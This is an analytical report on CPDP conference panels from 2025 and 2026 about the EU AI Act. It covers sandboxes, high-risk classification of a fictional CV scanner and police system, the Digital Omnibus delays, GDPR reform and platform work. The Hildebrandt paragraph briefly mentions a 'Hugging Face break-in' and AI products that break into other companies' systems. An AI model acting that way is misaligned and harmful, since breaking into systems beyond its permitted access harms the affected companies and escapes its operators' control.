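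Belda told the same panel that AESIA was already running a pilot sandbox with 12 companies and hoped to finish the final version about six months before the August 2026 deadline. Nathan Genicot of FARI, a Brussels AI institute, moderated a separate panel that day on the difficulties with sandboxes, and asked in particular how to involve data protection authorities and civil society.

Thiago Moraes, a VUB researcher who has advised a national regulator, pointed to the number of authorities involved. A company with a medical app that profiles patients might need advice from the medical device regulator, the data protection authority and whoever supervises AI. The Dutch were planning a single desk that would take a company's proposal and pass it to the right regulators. Conventus Law describes a draft law that keeps this idea, under which the Dutch market surveillance authorities would run one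 sandbox together, with a digital portal for applications.

Sam Jungyun Choi of the law firm Covington & Burling said that companies get frustrated when they finish a sandbox and find that they still have separate duties under data protection or sector rules. Large companies in particular hesitate to approach a regulator, because they may reveal a breach it would not otherwise have found. The Act's protection from fines helps, but it covers other laws, such as the GDPR, only if the authorities responsible for them took part in the sandbox and the company followed their guidance. This is a strong practical reason to involve the data protection authority from the start.

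Sophie Tomlinson of the Datasphere Initiative, which had mapped more than 150 sandboxes worldwide, asked whether a sandbox result from one country would count in another. Article 58 of the Act requires the Commission's common rules to ensure that taking part in a sandbox has the same legal effects across the EU. A company also receives an exit report, which authorities must take "positively into account" when they assess the product. But the report is not a certificate, and an authority in another country can still find fault with the system.

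Moraes had traced sandboxes from finance through energy to data protection and found that they rarely offer the exemption from the rules that some companies may hope for. At most, a regulator might give temporary permission or more time to comply. The main attraction was advice, along with credibility with investors. The AI Act mostly fits this pattern. Its one real concession is Article 59, which lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing AI for certain public interests, such as health, and meet strict conditions.

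The panel agreed that civil society should have a role, but that this takes money. A company can treat weeks in a sandbox as an investment in its product, whereas a patients' group gets nothing comparable for its time. The Act requires the Commission to make it easier for such groups to take part, but gives them no right to do so and no budget. Alex Moltzau of the AI Office, who spoke in a personal capacity, said that countries' capacity varied widely, so the smaller ones may find it hard to pay for anyone beyond their own staff.

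### Rights that wait and rules that move

The sharpest disagreement on the *Emerging Patterns* panel was about what had gone wrong with EU digital law. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, blamed delay. Parliament and the governments often pass a law that grants a right but leaves the details to a later "delegated act" by the Commission. "If a delegated act arrives two years late, the right exists only on paper," he said, according to the session report. He gave the example of researchers' access to data from large online platforms under the Digital Services Act. The Commission adopted the missing rules in July 2025, and they took effect that October, about 20 months after the law had begun to apply in full.

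Charles-Albert Helleputte of the law firm King & Spalding, which advises companies, blamed the EU's "101 digital laws" and its repeated changes to them before the older ones had taken hold. He wanted a central enforcer to handle the most important cases and local regulators to handle the routine ones. The bookseller Booktopia's listing for the conference book includes a chapter by Helleputte that calls for a fundamental reshaping of GDPR enforcement.

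Both complaints soon applied to the AI Act. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the EU later postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027. Spielkamp would see this as another right that exists only on paper. A company that had prepared for the original date could cite the delay as an example of the moving target Helleputte complained about.

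But their remedies conflict. Spielkamp accepted the need for coherent laws but suspected that "simplification" was a way of removing safeguards. Maximilian von Grafenstein, a law professor in Berlin, proposed judging such disputes by whether the value created by using data exceeds the risks and the cost of compliance. This test works for paperwork that protects nobody, but less well for a rejected job applicant, who bears the risk while the employer gets the value.

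Karolina Mojzesowicz of the Commission conceded that cross-border GDPR cases were still slow, and said that newer laws set procedural deadlines to avoid the same delays.

### A CV scanner called CVision

At the same time as the EDPS panel, 23 people took part in a workshop on a fictional case, which Peter Hense and Tea Mustać of the German law firm Spirit Legal had based on a real product. In the case, a company called CVision sells software that screens job applications using hiring criteria supplied by the employer. Four groups had 15 minutes to prepare, then argued in pairs about whether CVision was the provider and whether its software was high-risk. Nobody filmed the workshop, so the rapporteurs' account is the main record.

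The groups disagreed about who the provider was. One group, relying on Article 3(2), called CVision the "developer" of a flexible foundation that its clients adapted and used, and argued that the clients were therefore responsible. The opposing group replied that CVision designed a complete screening system, with methods such as decision trees, and that clients changed little.

Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider and Article 3(4) defines a deployer. Article 3(2) is the wrong provision because it defines "risk", and the Act has no separate role of "developer". If CVision developed the scanner and sells it under its own name, it is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Entering the employer's criteria doesn't change this if CVision designed the product to work that way.

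The first group would have a better case if the employer had commissioned the scanner and put it into use under its own name, because the employer would then be the provider and CVision a supplier. Under Article 25, a client that rebranded or substantially modified the finished scanner would also become the provider. The participants were therefore right to ask what the contract said and when the parties had signed it, though the date alone doesn't determine who the provider is. The Act places heavier duties on the provider than on the deployer, so the rapporteurs were wrong to note that the deployer carries a high burden "compared to the provider".

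One side argued that CVision's scanner was not high-risk because it only pre-screened structured data and a human made the final decision. The other side argued that it was, but cited "Article 6(2)(a)", which does not exist. The correct basis is Article 6(2) together with point 4(a) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. That point covers AI intended for recruitment or selection, including software to "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. The system doesn't have to make the decision, so the point covers CVision's scanner even if a manager chooses every new employee.

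The best defence is the exemption in Article 6(3), for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the decision. The system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
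- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The scanner plainly influences the result if a manager sees only the 20 applications it ranked highest and never considers the other 300, even though pre-screening sounds like preparation. The exemption also excludes profiling. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Scoring applicants on how well they would do a job fits that definition closely.

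CVision's scanner is therefore high-risk if it scores or ranks applicants. A tool that only converted CVs to a common format might not be high-risk, though its provider would have to document why. A decision tree written by hand, with no machine learning, might not count as an AI system.

The rapporteurs recorded "no clear legal solution" and asked the hosts for more guidance on the correct reasoning. The facts left some room for argument, but much of the uncertainty came from citing the wrong provisions. No authority can yet decide the question for a real scanner, because the high-risk duties for recruitment tools have not begun to apply.

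### Fundamental rights and the purpose of data protection

A technically sound hiring tool can still discriminate. The day before, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) had run a panel on how to assess such harms. CPDP's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks of AI* lists FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, Hanne Juncher of the Council of Europe and Kilian Gross of the AI Office. Gross's unit had prepared the original proposal for the Act. All four were officials, so nobody represented the companies that would have to carry out assessments or the people evaluated by their systems.

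Juncher presented HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor looks at the context in which people will use the system, consults those affected, judges how serious and likely the harms are, and plans how to reduce them. The duties of providers and certain deployers come from the AI Act, as stated in the panel's description. The Council of Europe's *Computers, Privacy, and Data Protection (CPDP) Conference 2025* (2025) mistakenly attributes them to the Council's own AI convention, which binds states and lets them decide how to put it into practice.

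Governments have been much quicker to name bodies that protect fundamental rights than to name the Act's enforcers. All 27 had done so by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, although Hungary and Latvia list one each and Germany lists 20. These bodies can ask for a high-risk system's documentation. If that isn't enough to establish a breach, they have to ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test, but six countries had no such authority. In April 2026, Rautio was still stressing the "critical need" for impact assessments (FRA, 2026).

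Mireille Hildebrandt, an emeritus professor at VUB, had taken a wider view on the opening night, 20 May. CPDP's *Tuesday 20 May* (2025) announced her keynote on the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), the worldwide influence of EU law and the importance of privacy for constitutional democracy. In the resulting paper, *Geo-economics, Data Protection and AI*, Hildebrandt (2025) argued that AI's demand for electricity, water and rare earth minerals is changing international law and that AGI is an ideology. She defended the European habit of governing AI as "a normal technology". The Hugging Face break-in challenges that view, since product law was not written for products that break into other companies' systems. But it also strengthens the case for binding rules, which Hildebrandt wanted Europe to defend against pressure from the US, Russia and China.

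Two senior EDPS officials appeared to disagree about the identity of data protection at the end of the conference. At the close of the EDPS panel, Cervera Navas said that regulators had developed "tunnel vision" about human rights, should also think about creating public value, and might consider dropping the name "data protection". His superior, Wiewiórowski, closed the conference the next day. "We must defend the identity of data protection," he said (Wiewiórowski, 2025, *The World Is Watching*), repeating his 2024 message that the field had not turned into "everything AI". The AI Act added to the safeguards in existing law without replacing any of them.

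He did want regulators to work together, and pointed to a new forum for authorities from different fields and a network of AI correspondents that the EU's institutions had joined voluntarily. Because his office supervises those institutions under both laws, it would have to reconcile the two views itself.

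## The 2026 panels on testing and amending the AI Act

CPDP met again from 19 to 22 May 2026. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were still legally due to apply in ten weeks. Negotiators had agreed on 7 May to postpone them, but Parliament and the Council had not yet voted on the deal. Nobody could yet say how the rules worked in ordinary use. The closest evidence came from regulatory sandboxes, where companies and regulators had practised applying them.

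### What the sandbox pilots found

At the EDPS's panel on 20 May, Aleida Alcaide of Spain's digital ministry described the most advanced pilot. Spain created the legal basis in 2023 and spent about 18 months writing guidance. The pilot covered twelve high-risk systems in fields such as medical devices, employment, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The companies received training, drew up action plans, and then assessed their own systems. A multidisciplinary group of experts and several authorities, including the data protection authority, helped.

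According to CPDP's session report, Alcaide said that the companies liked the scheme but that it was hard work for start-ups, which had to commit both lawyers and engineers. The companies particularly wanted to learn how the AI Act fits with data protection law. Alcaide wanted future sandboxes to offer testing facilities and not become compliance checklists.

This is decent evidence about cost but weak evidence about safety, because the pilot ended in self-assessment and the session report doesn't give the number of systems that met the requirements. If the companies volunteered, as is usual, their good opinion of the regulators is also weak evidence about companies that didn't take part.

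Germany had more trouble. Yvonne Finger of the Bundesnetzagentur said her agency had run a pilot on medical devices with the federal data protection authority to find out what companies expected and what help regulators could give. The two authorities worked well together, but dealing with the medical authorities was difficult and slow. She advised others to settle how authorities will cooperate before a sandbox opens. She added that market surveillance authorities lacked AI expertise and that the EU's technical standards for AI were still missing.

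Thiago Moraes had warned of this problem with medical apps in 2025. At a panel on health data the next day, Anastasiya Kiseleva of VUB said that a company reusing health data to develop an AI medical device could face up to 12 supervisory bodies, though usually four, according to CPDP's report. The 2025 argument for involving data protection authorities from the start also held up, since both countries did so and the Spanish companies wanted that advice. The worry about poorer countries' capacity looks stronger than before, because if Germany is short of AI expertise, smaller states probably are too.

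Antonino Rotolo of the University of Bologna spoke for EUSAiR, a project that helps the AI Office and national governments set up sandboxes and is involved in about 80 pilots. He thought a sandbox for getting products to market quickly needs a different design from one for teaching regulators. Some experiments need only a simulation, while others need real-world testing, which can create its own data protection problems.

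David Dab of Microsoft, who said he had not set up a sandbox himself, argued that these design choices decide which companies apply. He said start-ups want to reduce legal uncertainty and investment risk as fast as possible, so a sandbox has to give them early answers that remain valid outside it. He preferred this kind of cooperation to audits, which he considered more adversarial. His account of what start-ups want is reasonable, but a company as large as Microsoft has its own reasons to prefer advice to audits.

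Alessandro Mantelero, the law professor who had campaigned for fundamental rights impact assessments, asked from the audience whether so much experimenting would lead countries to interpret the Act differently. Rotolo replied that many of the duties are unclear and regulators are inexperienced, so they have to work things out with providers. Dab said the GDPR had caused the same uncertainty and still did. Both were right, but they conceded Mantelero's point. Sophie Tomlinson's question from 2025, whether a result from one country would count in another, also remained open. The panel thought methods of cooperation might transfer more easily than results.

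### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, called for amending the Act before most of it applied. The main reason was that the technical standards were late, and without them companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start only once standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case of further delay. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

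White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU separated this proposal from the planned changes to the GDPR and other laws and hurried it through so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones arrived. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) cited critics who thought Europe was giving in to Big Tech. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main deadline it postponed.

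| Rule | Date now in force | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 | Four months' grace |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2027 | One year later |
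| Listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | One year later |

Besides moving dates, the Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, although the Commission can add safety requirements for AI under the machinery rules, according to Abreu Advogados' *AI Omnibus*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider enforcement role for the AI Office and a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which is no longer limited to providers of high-risk systems.

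"Watered-down" is a fair description of the delays and the machinery exemption, but the negotiators also reversed some of the Commission's cuts. According to iason's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules*, they restored the rule that sensitive data may be used to counter bias only when strictly necessary. They also kept the duty to register a listed system that its provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. For a rejected job applicant, the delay is probably the most important change, because a tool like the fictional CVision scanner can rank candidates until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

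The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. CPDP had held its main sessions on these models a year earlier. CPDP (2025) lists Utrecht University's panel on compliance, oversight and enforcement under the Act on 21 May 2025, and Microsoft's panel on risk assessment under the code of practice for general-purpose models the next day. The free-expression group Article 19 also seems to have planned a panel on the code, since the session's web address still mentions it, but the session of 21 May had a broader title about stress-testing the EU's digital rules. The Commission published the final code that July, so these speakers could discuss only drafts.

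### When simplification becomes deregulation

When CPDP met in 2026, the AI Act's amendments were nearly settled, but the GDPR's were still largely undecided. Panelists at the EDPB's session on 20 May therefore argued mostly about the GDPR, even though the session's title covered the whole Digital Omnibus.

The Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that the same file could be personal data for one company and not for another. The change would turn a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling into a general rule. In that case, which involved the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court held that data with the names replaced by codes is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it.

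Jan Kostijn Dieben of the Dutch permanent representation to the EU compared good simplification to pruning a tree without tearing out its roots. Augustin Reyna of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said the Commission was cutting at the roots. He thought lawmakers should not generalise from one ruling that depended heavily on its facts, especially without a proper evaluation. Victoria de Posson of the European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, welcomed the attempt to define personal data more clearly because companies "cannot have 27 different definitions". She denied that the Omnibus mainly helped Big Tech.

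De Posson has identified a real problem, but the proposed solution could make it worse. Two days later, speakers at a panel run by noyb pointed out that a company's status could change with a software update, and that advertising firms could escape the GDPR by saying they don't intend to identify anyone.

Although Charles-Albert Helleputte had criticised the number of EU digital laws in 2025, the Commission did not convince him. He wanted a review of how authorities enforce the GDPR, and thought the slow construction of data centres was a bigger handicap for Europe. The panel said less about AI itself. Dieben observed that lawmakers may not understand a technology if they act early, but that it may already have changed society if they wait.

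The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held the second-day panel that dealt most directly with both Omnibus proposals. Karolina Mojzesowicz of the Commission argued that clearer rules would reduce compliance costs without lowering protection. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, supported simpler cookie rules and a single platform for reporting incidents. But he objected that the looser conditions for AI training would apply to companies of every size, so the firms with the most data and infrastructure would gain most. Mojzesowicz replied that the exemptions were for small businesses. The rapporteur noted a "heated discussion".

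Orla Lynskey of University College London made the main point about the AI Act, warning that "minimal risk" systems would no longer have to register, so outsiders could not check how companies had classified them. Her reasoning was good, but the information was out of date, at least as CPDP's rapporteur recorded it. The agreement of 7 May had already restored the duty to register, which applies to systems on the high-risk list that providers consider exempt, not to minimal-risk systems in general.

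The GDPR proposal also contained a special provision on legitimate interests as a basis for developing AI. Midas Nouwens of the Dutch data protection authority, speaking on another panel that day, found this puzzling because the authority's unfinished analysis suggested that existing law already allowed it. The EDPB's 2024 opinion supports that reading. Nouwens added that reviewing the Omnibus had taken staff away from other work, including guidance on whether companies can lawfully develop generative AI at all.

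Markus Wünschelbaum of the Hamburg authority doubted that the package would pass before 2029, because impact assessments were missing. He presumably meant the GDPR changes, which were still under negotiation when the AI amendments entered into force.

EPIC's panel on 22 May discussed how far American deregulation had driven these developments. The United States has no general federal privacy law to repeal, but Calli Schroeder of EPIC said the government could still deregulate by weakening its agencies or telling them to do less. She added that technology companies lobby against state laws, and that the US uses trade agreements to press other countries for looser rules. Michael Veale said the US had also influenced Britain, including the creation of its AI Security Institute.

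Tomaso Falchetta of Privacy International cautioned that domestic companies and politics also matter, as in India and Brazil. The same applies to the Omnibus. The Commission relied on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published in September 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election, so American pressure may have contributed but cannot be the whole explanation. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, thought the EU's main problem was that it enforces its existing laws too slowly, and Helleputte's view was similar.

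### A fictional police system

A workshop on 20 May showed how much remains unclear even where the rules already apply. The University of Luxembourg organised it as part of a project on digital investigations that Paul De Hert leads with Katalin Ligeti. Gianmarco Gori of VUB gave participants a case from "Cipidipia", a country whose name is a pun on CPDP. Its interior ministry wants to fight human trafficking with a set of tools called PERSEPHONE:

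- **DIKTYON**, which a police cybercrime unit builds itself, monitors social media. The unit trains it on public posts, police files, criminal convictions and data from an anti-trafficking network.
- **ATLAS** adds location data to map risky border crossings and send alerts.
- **MEDUSA**, built with a company called CrystalBall, combines all this with a police database to give individuals risk scores.
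- **AMPHOREÚS** shares intelligence with foreign border forces and Frontex, the EU's border agency.

The AI Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Participants disagreed about whether MEDUSA was banned or only high-risk, and some thought it might matter that the aim was to protect victims. The Act partly supports that distinction, because its high-risk list includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim. MEDUSA is therefore high-risk if it scores possible victims, but banned if it scores possible traffickers from their profiles alone. If it helps officers assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime, it is high-risk but not banned. If a system did all three, each use would have to be classified separately.

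Participants also disagreed about which data protection law applies. The Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for the police, governs the use of personal data to prevent and investigate crime. Juraj Sajfert of VUB argued that it does not cover developing and testing a tool, so the GDPR applies until the police deploy it. Others thought the directive applied from the start because DIKTYON has only a policing purpose. During development, some authorities rely on the GDPR's provisions for scientific research, a practice participants called legally uncertain and even opportunistic. Several also insisted that criminal procedure law must specifically authorise the tool. Without that authorisation, the police could comply with both the AI Act and data protection law and still be unable to use the tool in an investigation.

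The argument for "joint providership" came from MEDUSA. CrystalBall cannot design the system without the ministry's data and specifications, and the ministry cannot build it alone. The GDPR allows two bodies to be joint controllers, who must divide the duties between them, and a participant asked whether the AI Act needed something similar. Gori suggested treating the ministry as the "strategic provider", because CrystalBall could not assess the system's conformity by itself.

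The Act already allows that result if the ministry uses the system under its own name. But CrystalBall would then have only the lighter obligations of a supplier, even though it understands the model best. Joint providership would close that gap, but each partner might then blame the other.

Participants said police forces in several countries already use comparable tools, often as pilots. One participant summed up the attitude as "everyone else is doing it, so why not". The ban already applies, but the high-risk duties for policing do not. Public authorities generally have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

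### Who checks the software that manages workers

On 20 May, Gloria González Fuster chaired a panel on the EU's Platform Work Directive, with a focus on women's work. The directive regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, pay or discipline workers. Governments had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, a year before the AI Act's high-risk rules for employment reach platform workers such as delivery riders and drivers.

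Aída Ponce del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute explained that half of the directive creates a presumption that platform workers are employees, which a platform can rebut. The other half restricts the use of data about workers' emotions and gives workers a right to explanations and human review. She disliked the term "algorithmic management" because people manage through software, and somebody designs the rules. If managers can blame an algorithm, they are harder to hold responsible.

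An audience member asked whether labour inspectors would audit these systems. Ponce del Castillo doubted it. Inspectors check physical working conditions and cannot examine software, while data protection authorities can inspect a company's servers. The directive makes labour authorities responsible for its employment provisions and data protection authorities responsible for its algorithmic ones. It requires them to cooperate but does not specify how, so the trouble Germany had in its medical pilot could easily recur. Mireia Llobera Vila of the University of Valencia said that Spain goes further by requiring every company that uses such algorithms, not only platforms, to inform the labour authority, but she admitted that audits would still be hard.

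Llobera Vila also doubted that a law inspired by delivery riders would suit other workers. The law can cover a cleaner who finds work through an app if the platform controls enough of the job, for instance by setting prices and penalties. But inspectors cannot easily enter private homes, and migrant women may risk deportation if they complain. Madeleine Thomas, who founded the image-protection company Image Angel after ten years in online sex work, said workers wanted platforms to explain decisions and announce changes in advance, so that they could adapt when their income fell.

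Workers can also investigate for themselves. At a panel on 21 May chaired by Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, Six Silberman of the University of Oxford described how Uber drivers in Britain had requested their personal data under data protection law and pooled it. According to CPDP's report, the combined records showed that pay had declined, despite Uber's claims to the contrary.

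This is the best example from the 2026 sessions of people using an existing right to hold an algorithm's owner to account. But drivers who volunteer their data may not be typical, and the company still holds the complete record. A Dutch privacy lawyer suggested that transparency laws would work better than individual data rights. Silberman agreed, but said employers did not want to give up the information, so workers had to collect it themselves.

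He warned that new legal proposals might restrict the practice. The GDPR part of the Omnibus is a likely example. Alexandra Jaspar of the Belgian data protection authority told noyb's panel that the Commission wanted to limit access requests to people who are checking their data or whether it is used lawfully, and gave the example of an employee who wants to see the data behind a redundancy. According to CPDP, she thought companies would gain new grounds to refuse requests. Mojzesowicz had insisted the day before that the Commission only wanted to stop abuse. A good test of this would be whether drivers could still request data to negotiate better pay.

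Kristina Zenner of Germany's federal data protection authority favoured collective bargaining about data, but only alongside individual rights. She wanted representatives to have legal duties towards the people they speak for, and minorities to have a veto. Silberman likewise said that any collective body has power of its own and must answer for how it uses that power.

### The question for 2027

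The next edition will mark CPDP's twentieth anniversary and take place in March instead of May, under the title *What We Owe the Future*. The Dutch data protection authority is helping to organise a track on cooperation between supervisors. The organisers have asked for experiences of success and failure rather than "abstract calls for cooperation".

CPDP planned to publish the preliminary programme on 14 December 2026. The AI topic in the call is "Artificial intelligence at a crossroads". Its question is "what kind of AI development should we pursue?" as regulation, business models and AI's effects on society change.
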